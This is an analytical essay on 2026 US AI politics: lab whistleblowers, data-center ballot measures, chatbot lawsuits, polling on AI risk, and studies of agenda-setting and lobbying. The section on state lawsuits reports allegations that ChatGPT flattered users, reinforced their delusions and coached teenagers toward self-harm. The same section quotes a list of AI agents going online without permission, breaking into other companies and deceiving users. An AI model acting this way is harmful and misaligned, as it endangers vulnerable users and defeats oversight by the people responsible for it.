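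None of these American protections clearly covers a Signal conversation with an outside researcher. SB 53 can cover a report to a superior, however, so it could apply to the warnings that Korbak and Balesni say they gave inside OpenAI. OpenAI's denial that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns therefore matters legally as well as for its reputation. An employee would still have to show that the warning described a danger the law covers, and it is unclear whether a trend toward less readable models would qualify.

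One way people have reduced the risk of speaking out without legal protection is to do so in a large group. Wang signed the summer's petition for slowing AI development alongside 1,385 others, by Wang's estimate 8–10% of the staff of the leading companies, and no company could easily fire that many. But because a petition reveals no confidential information, the public can learn from it how insiders feel but not what they have seen.

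Staff can also resign before speaking out. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit in October 2026 and wrote that leaving to sound the alarm had become "something of a cliché", as quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. The drawback for the dispute is that a former employee's inside knowledge goes out of date within months.

In 2026, the most effective route from confidential testing to public debate ran through an outside evaluator. METR received OpenAI's logs and published a report. Jacob Coxon, then a researcher at Anthropic, read it and resigned days later with a warning that helped turn AI safety into a national argument. Because the report was public, Coxon could quote it without leaking anything.

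Confidential testing depends on what companies let evaluators see. After a pilot that put METR and Redwood staff inside OpenAI, METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. Anthropic has promised METR's staff "employee-like access" and told its own employees to share information with them, except in a few categories. One of these is model architecture, which determines whether a model's reasoning stays readable.

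## Data centers, children's chatbots and the wider public

According to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), the argument over AI's risks "reached a crescendo" in September 2026, the month Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. But many Americans had already entered AI politics for other reasons. Some were fighting a data center, a warehouse-like building full of the computers that train and run AI models, and others were parents worried about what a chatbot might tell a child. Neither dispute required technical knowledge, so both met one of Cobb and Elder's conditions for an issue to spread.

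### Power bills and zoning boards

People who live near a planned data center tend to worry about electricity, water, noise and land. US electricity prices rose 6.9% in 2025, and data centers accounted for about 40% of the growth in demand, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Fuel and grid repairs also affect bills, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the price rise data centers caused. Jamil Davis, an organizer with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, said people brought up utility bills and data centers at almost every door, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

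In a Politico poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% of respondents initially supported a new data center in their area and 28% opposed it. Support fell to 23% if it would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50.

Mother Jones traces much of the national fight over data centers to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups challenged the lack of public oversight and the pollution from a facility owned by Elon Musk's xAI. The groups saw it as a question of environmental racism, about who benefits from industry and who has to live beside it. They wanted a say in whether companies built such facilities in their neighborhoods.

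Opponents of data centers benefit from official inaction, an advantage that critics of AI models lack. A company that wants to build on farmland often needs a local board to rezone the land and may also want a tax break, so opponents gain from every delay. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion, about as many projects as in all of 2025, according to figures from the tracker Data Center Watch cited in Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power*.

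Few opponents of data centers raised the concerns of AI safety researchers. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% of whom opposed data centers in their communities. When asked to explain their views in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Another 13% broadly distrusted AI and its industry. One person in this last group wanted AI "proven safe" before companies released it on a large scale, which is close to what the signers of the 2025 superintelligence statement asked for.

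Some popular reasons for opposing data centers are also weak. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* agrees with safety advocates who think local campaigns greatly exaggerate the centers' water use. The blogger Andy Masley argues that people in AI safety should not repeat the "goofy statistics" behind much of the backlash, even if doing so might help their cause. This advice is sensible because the public can't easily check the group's main warnings, and people who catch researchers exaggerating about water have less reason to believe them about superintelligence.

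### The vote on November 3

On election day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects. Other trackers' counts differ slightly. Mother Jones reports that more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives. A group called Data Center Resistance estimates that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

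Many of these measures were milder than the headlines. According to the headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), all ten states voted to ban data centers, but the article counts at least six localities that chose an outright ban. Measures in the Midwest often capped a project's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts, and some measures lasted only 180 days. One of the strictest, in Kansas, imposed a ten-year ban on centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio. Citizens also tend to put a measure on the ballot where opposition is already strong, so the local results alone would exaggerate national opposition.

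The new limits may even help companies that built early. State law often protects projects that already have approval, and The National Law Review notes that existing centers will face less competition from new ones and may be able to charge higher rents.

Data centers were also an issue in statewide races. Texas accounts for roughly a quarter of the US data center capacity due to open by 2030, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Governor Greg Abbott had predicted in 2025 that the state would be the "epicenter of AI development", then announced in 2026 that Texas would stop issuing permits for data centers. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called this a pause "in name only", promised a moratorium on construction and won. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown's Senate campaign attacked Jon Husted for voting to give data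 center developers tax breaks. The Republicans' own Senate campaign committee had called the issue an "anchor" around Husted's neck, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Keisha Lance Bottoms, who also ran partly on a moratorium, won the governorship of Georgia.

All three winners were Democrats in a year when Democrats won almost everywhere. The trade group leader Adam Kovacevich dismissed talk of a data center election as "wish-casting" and called the vote a referendum on Trump and the economy. The August survey offers some evidence against his view, because opponents of data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But some respondents may have chosen a candidate first and then adopted the candidate's view of data centers.

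### Chatbots, courts and attorneys general

The dispute over children's use of chatbots began with teenagers' suicides. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Three months later the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT before his suicide. Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats in November 2025. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

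Catastrophic risk had needed new laws because nobody could sue over harm that had not yet happened. Garcia could bring ordinary negligence and defective product claims. A lawsuit does not need a legislative majority, and a court can order a company to hand over its records.

On October 13, 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, Governor Newsom signed SB 243, which covers chatbots designed for companionship. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must regularly remind users they know are minors that they are talking to a machine. People injured by a violation can sue for damages, a right that SB 53 does not give to victims of a catastrophe. Legislators could write a stricter law about chatbots partly because the victims were identifiable and their parents could testify.

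State attorneys general made the courts a third venue for the debate. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on October 14 Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana filed separate suits in their own state courts. According to the Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*, their main argument is that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so people would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. The states allege that OpenAI broke consumer protection laws by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety, and that it created a public nuisance.

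These consumer laws already existed, so the attorneys general did not have to wait for Congress or, as *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) points out, for federal rules. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, said, "We are not going to hold our breath." Relying on consumer law also gives "safe" a narrower meaning, because a judge can compare what OpenAI told parents with what its product did, without deciding whether a future model might escape control.

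OpenAI's spokesperson said no system was perfect and that the company had added protections for particular age groups, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). He added that OpenAI wanted to work with states on "realistic" policies for the whole industry. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Beyond protections for children, the states want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). In a passage quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026), Kobach listed agents that had gone online without permission, broken into other companies and deceived their users. The states thus brought the researchers' concern about loss of control into eight state courts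 as part of a consumer protection case.

The attorneys general will probably struggle to win that order. A judge would need a way to tell whether a model is aligned, and researchers do not have one. A ban on self-improving models also has little to do with a teenager's conversation with a chatbot. The demand may be more useful as a bargaining position in settlement talks.

### Concern about AI and its weight in a vote

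Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys for Our World in Data, all of which recruited people at random. In all five, more Americans were negative about AI than positive. In the Pew Research Center's survey, concerned people outnumbered excited people by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026, though Pew slightly changed the question's introduction.

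The table lists that comparison alongside four other accounts. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers a poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) and the NBC News exit poll are about voting. All the polls date from 2026.

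| Poll | Question | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, March | Whether AI will do more harm or more good | 55% harm, 34% good | Roser |
| Pew, June | Whether AI's growing use in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited | 52% concerned, 9% excited, 37% equally both | Roser |
| Quinnipiac, September | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 38% very, 35% somewhat | Roser |
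| AP-NORC, October | How fast AI is developing | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" | Los Angeles Times |
| AP-NORC, October | How important it is for the US government to ensure AI stays under human control | About 80% "extremely" or "very" | Los Angeles Times |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | How great the risk is of human extinction due to AI's growth | 33% "high risk" | The Pulse of NH |
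| Pew, October | How important AI is to the respondent's vote | 44% "very important" | Pew Research Center |
| NBC exit poll, November | How much AI and data centers mattered to the vote for Congress | 23% "crucial", 33% "major" | Nazzaro and Frazin |

Roser reads the September result as showing that 73% of Americans believe AI could threaten humanity's survival, but a person can be "somewhat concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen and still think it unlikely. When pollsters asked adults to rate the risk a month later, a third called extinction a high risk, compared with 73% for AI breaking into secure computer systems and 65% for AI eliminating many jobs. Even so, a third of adults is a large share for a fear held by a small research community ten years earlier.

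The public also wanted less drastic action than many campaigners did. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September survey in which most people worried that models would act on their own to harm someone. Most wanted AI to slow down, but very few wanted to stop it completely.

Concern did not always decide votes. The NBC result of 56% does not show that the issue was decisive, because voters could give several factors the same weight. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* notes that larger shares cited government corruption, the cost of living, the Iran war and immigration enforcement. Nazzaro and Frazin say the question was about data centers, while the center and others say it covered AI and data centers together. If it combined the two, the result does not distinguish voters angry about power bills from those afraid of superintelligence.

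In Pew's pre-election survey, AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, far behind the economy, which 84% of voters called very important. Yet 61% said they disliked leaders who supported building data centers nearby, and only 8% liked them. Supporting a data center could therefore lose a candidate votes even though AI was not most voters' main concern. But opposition to data centers did not always change votes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most self-identified Republicans in its exit poll opposed a new data center in their area, but they still voted mainly for Republicans.

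### Whether a broad coalition helps

Campaigners for rules on catastrophic risk disagree about whether to welcome these newcomers. Supporters of a coalition argue partly that a larger movement would have more influence, since politicians respond to what voters want. They also note that parents, neighbors and safety researchers are often angry at the same few companies. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that everyday grievances may get extinction risk onto the agenda. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told the site that people who worry about present harms can still "believe in Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. The CBS exit poll gives this some support, because voters who expected AI to do more harm than good also opposed local data centers.

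The older worry among safety advocates is that legislators will deal with chatbots and power bills but leave out extinction risk, the reverse of the 2023 distraction argument. Some also doubt that the groups agree on much. Understanding AI notes that some opponents of AI dismiss warnings about extinction as industry hype, and that people who stop a data center in their own neighborhood may then lose interest. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* contrasts AI with climate change, where quarreling groups at least share the goal of slowing the warming. Other causes can be displaced too. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, worry that data centers distract from the concentration of power in AI companies.

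A more serious difficulty is that limiting data centers is a poor fit for concerns about AI safety. The Center for AI Safety argues that blocking data centers in some states will move them to others, and that a national ban would move them abroad. Developers can also make models more capable by using better algorithms on the same computers. A limit on data centers might slow the most expensive training, but it would not require a company to test or shut down a model.

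Several proposals have combined both kinds of concern, with mixed results. In March 2026 Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to ban data center construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. The bill would use local opposition to data centers as leverage for national rules. Congress has passed neither the ban nor the legislation. Doug Fiefia's Utah bill also combined the two concerns, but the White House objected to it despite its child-protection plans.

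California put the subjects in separate bills, and both became law within two weeks of each other. That is evidence against displacement, at least in a legislature with time for several AI bills in one session. The FRONTIER Act in Congress also keeps the subjects separate, by leaving state child-protection laws in place. None of these cases shows a child-safety or data center provision pushing catastrophic risk out of a bill. They also include no combined bill that became law, so the claim that a coalition brings votes is unproven in legislatures too.

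The other fear is that AI safety will become one party's cause. Climate legislation in the United States slowed once the parties divided over it, and some safety advocates think there is no time for AI legislation to slow in the same way. In the August survey, more Democrats (76%) than Republicans (52%) opposed having a data center nearby. The newly elected officials who favor strong measures such as a pause tend to come from the progressive wing, according to the Center for AI Safety, which names Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect for Michigan. But before the election, the public had not assigned the issue to either party. In the ABC poll, 49% trusted neither party to handle AI.

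Child safety has drawn more Republicans into the AI safety debate. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October are Republicans, and they asked for limits on self-improving AI a month after a Republican president called fears of AI a "hoax".

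## What studies across many documents and legislators found

The Republican attorneys general who sued OpenAI are some evidence that AI safety need not become one party's cause, but a handful of lawsuits can't settle the question. Well-known disputes are also an unrepresentative sample. People remember the Cambridge hearings and SB 1047 partly because those fights grew, and few people write about fights that stayed small. Several researchers have instead studied larger collections, such as all U.S. state legislators or five million tweets, though most of their data predate ChatGPT.

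### Attaching a bill to a friendlier subject

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, asked why the first state laws on AI often won votes from both parties. In December 2021 they invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey, and 129 offices (fewer than 2%) in 44 states responded, none of them from California or Texas.

The two parties agreed on general statements. Of those who answered, 65% wanted to start regulating AI immediately instead of waiting, and 73% considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties disagreed on more specific questions. Among Democrats, 67% favored formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, and 51% thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans.

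The sample included only about 43 Democrats, so chance alone could move any percentage for them by about 15 points in either direction. Chance can't explain a gap as large as the one over policing. But a sample this small could easily miss a moderate difference between the parties, so their apparent agreement is less certain. Legislators who volunteer for a survey about AI are also probably more interested in it than their colleagues.

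The researchers then looked at how legislators behaved. A policy subsystem is the network of officials, interest groups and experts who usually handle a subject such as insurance, and it has established ways of arguing. Jacobson and colleagues define subsystem shopping as trying to align a new issue with a favorable subsystem by choosing how to describe the problem, which remedy to propose and which groups to involve. Unlike venue shopping, it can leave the decision with the same legislature while changing which past disputes the issue brings to members' minds.

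Between 2019 and 2022, states enacted 19 laws specifically about AI, most of which set up study groups or encouraged innovation. Jacobson and colleagues examined five that imposed restrictions, one in Idaho and two each in Illinois and Colorado.

### How an Idaho bill won a unanimous vote

In 2019 Idaho became the first state to regulate pretrial risk assessment, software that helps courts decide whether to release people who are awaiting trial. Representative Chaney, a Republican, sponsored the bill, HB 118. The bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias. It also opened the documents behind the software to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets.

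Supporters of the bill told a House committee that the software could let racial bias into the courts. Representative Hartgen replied that the software did not consider race or nationality. A lawyer for the state's criminal defense attorneys argued that the existing bail system already discriminated against people without money, and that the bill would obstruct a reform meant to fix this because of "a theoretical potential problem".

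Chaney then changed his argument, saying the main concern was that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave to each factor. Jeff Clayton of the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurance companies, urged the committee to require openness even if it could not agree on racial bias. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of an algorithm in Medicaid decisions. The case interested legislators who had opposed the bill. By then the committee was debating how the state uses software of any kind, a subject on which the parties had no fixed positions.

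The bill narrowly passed the committee. Chaney agreed to amend it, the requirement to prove a lack of bias was dropped, and the legislature passed the rest unanimously.

No law had restricted the software, so the bill's supporters were the challengers. They won by asking for less and changing the subject, without appealing to people outside the hearing room. This fits the theory that groups seek a favorable setting better than the theory that they widen the conflict. But Schattschneider would expect a group that is losing elsewhere to turn to government, and one group behind the bill had done so. Clayton had helped draft the bill, and bail insurers lose business when courts release people without bail.

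The word "shopping" may also suggest too much planning. Chaney moved to transparency after meeting resistance, which resembles the trial and error Pralle found among Canadian forest campaigners.

### Illinois and Colorado

In 2019 Illinois required companies to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyze video interviews. The bill passed with support from both parties, and two of the three witnesses who registered support at one House hearing represented the Chamber of Commerce. In 2021 legislators returned to the subject they had avoided. An amendment required companies to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state if the companies relied only on AI to choose whom to interview in person. A small group of Republicans voted against it, although it included no penalties.

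Jacobson and colleagues suspect the earlier agreement was shallow. Democrats may have accepted notification as a first step, while Republicans may have hoped it would prevent stricter rules. Representative Flowers, a Democrat, had warned that notification alone might give employers cover to use the technology without dealing with discrimination.

Colorado passed two laws a year apart, and the votes were very different:

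| | Insurance pricing, 2021 | Facial recognition, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to change | Private insurers | Police and public schools |
| Main requirement | Test their own systems for discrimination and report the results | Stop acquiring the technology while a working group develops policy |
| Main argument | Discrimination against protected groups | Discrimination, among several other concerns |
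| Witnesses against the bill or for major changes | 10 insurance associations, two chambers of commerce, two insurance agents | A security trade association and Clearview AI, which sells the technology |
| Witnesses in favor | 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups | Six academics, among others |
| Vote | Along party lines | Republicans divided |

The facial recognition law was stricter than the insurance bill because it stopped purchases instead of asking for reports. Some of the insurance bill's loudest Republican opponents still voted for the facial recognition law, so strictness cannot explain the difference. Jacobson and colleagues argue that including schools helped separate the facial recognition bill from the usual partisan fight over policing. They also credit the academics, whom legislators of both parties had said they would consult on ethical questions.

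Other explanations are just as plausible. Insurers had lobbied statehouses for decades, whereas Clearview AI, founded in 2017, had little lobbying experience. The police were also divided, since a representative of the police chiefs' association supported a pause. The two laws differ in every row of the table, so two votes are not enough to establish which difference mattered. The researchers also studied only bills that became law, so any failed attempts are missing and nobody can calculate from these cases how often subsystem shopping works. Colorado's 2024 AI Act later returned to the issue of discrimination.

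### Stories and expert information

Two of the same researchers had already tested whether legislators pay more attention to experts than to stories. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices for *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023). They randomly assigned each office one of six emails, which offered a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or only background on the think tank, and described AI as a matter of either economic competition or ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

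The researchers counted clicks on the story or fact sheet, and registrations and attendance at a webinar for legislators. Compared with the background email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and a story by 34%. Stories therefore drew about 5% more engagement than fact sheets (1.34 ÷ 1.28), which Schiff and Schiff treat as a tie. A later summary, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), adds that the ethical and economic descriptions worked equally well with both parties. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions responded more, as did legislators in states that had not yet passed an AI law.

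Because the researchers assigned the emails at random, the differences in engagement probably came from the emails themselves. A plain story interested officials as much as a fact sheet did, which suggests that campaigners without technical knowledge can get legislators' attention on a technical subject.

However, more attention does not necessarily change votes. The practical effect also depends on the starting click rate, since a 34% increase raises a 3% rate to about 4% but a 30% rate to about 40%. Every email came from a think tank, so the stories may have benefited from an expert's reputation. The same story from an angry constituent might have done better or worse.

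### Whether Congress follows public talk

If widening a dispute works, politicians should talk more about AI after the public does. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, looked for this pattern from 2017 to 2019 in 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles. Schiff used lists of keywords to identify whether each text discussed innovation, ethics or competition with other countries. A text could fall into more than one category.

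Two series that both rise over time can look connected when they are not. Schiff therefore used a standard method for data over time, known as ARIMA, which in its simplest form here is

$$y_t = \beta x_t + \eta_t, \qquad \eta_t = \eta_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t + \theta\varepsilon_{t-1}.$$

Here $y_t$ is the number of tweets by Congress in week $t$ and $x_t$ is the number by the public. The term $\eta_t$ carries over whatever was already pushing Congress's number up or down the week before, and $\varepsilon_t$ is that week's random surprise. What remains, $\beta$, measures whether Congress tweeted more than its own past would suggest in weeks when the public did too. The table gives the effect of an unusually busy week for the public, one standard deviation above normal:

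| Subject | Congress's usual tweets per week | Extra tweets | Increase | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI tweets | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

The P-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if no real effect existed, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. In the other direction, a busy week in Congress raised the public's tweets by only 2.4%.

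This method compares tweets from the same week, so it can't establish whose attention changed first. Schiff also used vector autoregression, which predicts each of the three series from the previous two weeks of all three. Past tweets by the public helped predict Congress's attention to AI and explained about 9–10% of its variation, while past tweets by Congress did not help predict the public's attention. The pattern again held for AI in general and for innovation, but not for ethics or competition.

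Schiff concluded that the public leads Congress only when it talks about AI's economic side. The evidence that the public leads on economics is stronger than the evidence that it doesn't lead on ethics. The estimated effect for ethics is more than half the size of the one for innovation, and Congress as a whole posted fewer than two such tweets a week, which is too little data to show that the two effects differ.

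"The public" here means people who used #AI in a tweet. About 19% of their tweets mentioned innovation and 5% mentioned ethics, which may reflect who used the hashtag more than what Americans cared about. Over the three years, the share of Congress's AI tweets that mentioned ethics rose from almost none to about half, while the public's share barely changed. Members of Congress must have picked up the subject elsewhere, perhaps from academics, campaigners or the press. *Setting the Agenda for AI*, Schiff's 2022 dissertation, concluded that the American AI agenda remained "primarily expert-driven". It uses the same kinds of evidence as the two articles, so it does not confirm them independently.

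An outside event could also make the public appear to lead Congress, for example if a scandal prompted both to tweet and Congress did so a few days later. The study period ended three years before ChatGPT, when most voters had little reason to think about AI.

### Who speaks in newspapers and parliaments

Opening a debate to the public does not guarantee that new people will speak. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) searched Swedish newspapers for opinion pieces on AI published between January 2000 and October 2023. Of the 318 pieces found, 74 were really about AI. Academics wrote 31 of these, people from companies 15 and politicians 14. Sweden's political parties have traditionally led public opinion, so the politicians' small share might surprise Swedish voters more than it surprised the researchers.

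Three readers then sorted the pieces by the kind of risk at the center of the argument. Thirty-two focused on no risk, 31 on present or near-term risks, and 11 on hypothetical or existential ones. Politicians, nonprofits and computer scientists wrote none of the 11, although computer scientists wrote 15 pieces overall. The writers of the 11 were mostly mathematicians, economists and philosophers, and one mathematician wrote four. In Sweden, then, a few academics raised long-term danger publicly in a newspaper, but no politician did so there.

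These numbers are small, and some do not add up. The table that sorts politicians' pieces by risk contains 12, but the stated total is 14. The readers also divided the pieces among themselves, so the results depend on whether they all understood "long-term" in the same way. Editors choose opinion pieces partly for their authors' credentials, which favors professors.

American newspapers may quote an even narrower range of people. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which 67% of the people the New York Times quoted about AI represented technology companies and 6% represented civil society. If that is typical, a dispute can reach millions of readers while most of the people quoted still represent technology companies.

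In Germany, the setting affected the remedies people proposed more than the problems they described. The government adopted a national AI strategy in autumn 2018. In the year before and the year after, newspapers, members of parliament and groups answering a government consultation all emphasized technology, commerce and education. But the remedies newspapers discussed were mostly legal rules and self-regulation, while parliament talked more about investment and information. The comparison covers 1,035 statements, which one reader sorted by problem and remedy and a second checked.

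In the second year, newspaper coverage and parliamentary debate became more alike, mainly because regulation came up more in both. This trend is tentative, because two years is a short time and the consultation happened only once. But it suggests that people can agree on what a dispute is about and still look for the venue that will favor their solution.

### How industry keeps disputes technical

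Private influence is harder to count than tweets, so researchers have asked the people who see it. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture, which they define as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, and the experts included current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks in the United States and Europe.

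Experts named agenda-setting (steering which problems and solutions officials consider) in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy such as private meetings in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in 9. Two interviewees described issue containment. A former congressional staff member said companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared arguing with them to arguing with the military about its own statistics. An expert in Britain worried that a question in which many groups had a stake could become a technical exercise that excluded them.

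Companies' use of AI rules to affect competition came up in only three of the interviews, despite the suspicion that companies wanted licensing in 2023 to keep out smaller rivals. Most experts worried more about weak rules or having none, and one thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model cost a billion dollars.

Even so, most of the experts did not think that industry had captured American AI policy. Since they offered 14 different goals for regulation, they would have had trouble agreeing on what a captured policy looked like. The counts measure how many experts thought a method important, not how often companies used it. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible methods before asking about them, which may have prompted some answers. The researchers also avoided interviewing anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the companies'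 own account is missing.

The growth of lobbying is easier to document. Wei and colleagues cite a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen, which found that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023 and that industry had hired 85% of them. They also cite one expert's figure that 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI that year were with industry. These figures show who had access to policymakers but not whose positions prevailed.

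Birhane and colleagues listed 27 ways in which companies and governments can weaken regulation. They tested the list on 25 news articles, then applied it to 75 more from Reuters, and marked 249 instances across the 100 articles. The most common were attempts to shape public debate and ways of getting around existing law. The usual justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires light regulation.

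The study is not intended to measure how much capture occurs. Its categories are also broader than those of Wei and colleagues, because they include violations and disputed readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labor law. A company that loses a copyright case has not necessarily influenced any regulator. News reports are also a limited source for studying containment, because disputes that companies successfully keep quiet don't appear in Reuters. The sample therefore probably overstates how much of the industry's effort goes into public argument.

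### What a direct test would require

None of these studies measures whether the losing side was the one that widened the debate. Schiff counted how much people tweeted about AI, without sorting them into winning and losing sides. The emails to legislators came from a think tank that was not a party to any particular dispute. Wei and colleagues and Birhane and colleagues looked for industry influence but did not check whether industry was ahead at the time.

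A direct test would start with a sample of AI bills chosen without regard to fame, and record who was ahead and who first brought in outsiders. It would also need to be large. Baumgartner and colleagues found that 22% of challengers and 12% of defenders tried to mobilize the general public. If the gap in AI disputes is similar, the number of sides of each kind needed for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual threshold is about

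$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,(0.22 \times 0.78 + 0.12 \times 0.88)}{(0.22 - 0.12)^2} \approx 217.$$

That makes about 430 sides, twice as many as Baumgartner and colleagues had. State legislatures now consider enough AI bills in a single year to provide that many.

Hearing records could supply some of the evidence. In Colorado in 2021, 14 witnesses opposed the insurance bill or wanted major changes, and 12 groups supported it. The insurers were defending existing policy, but Democrats controlled the legislature, so the insurers had reason to expect defeat and to bring as many people as they could. Witness lists don't show who asked the witnesses to come, so researchers would still have to interview the people involved, as Baumgartner's team did.
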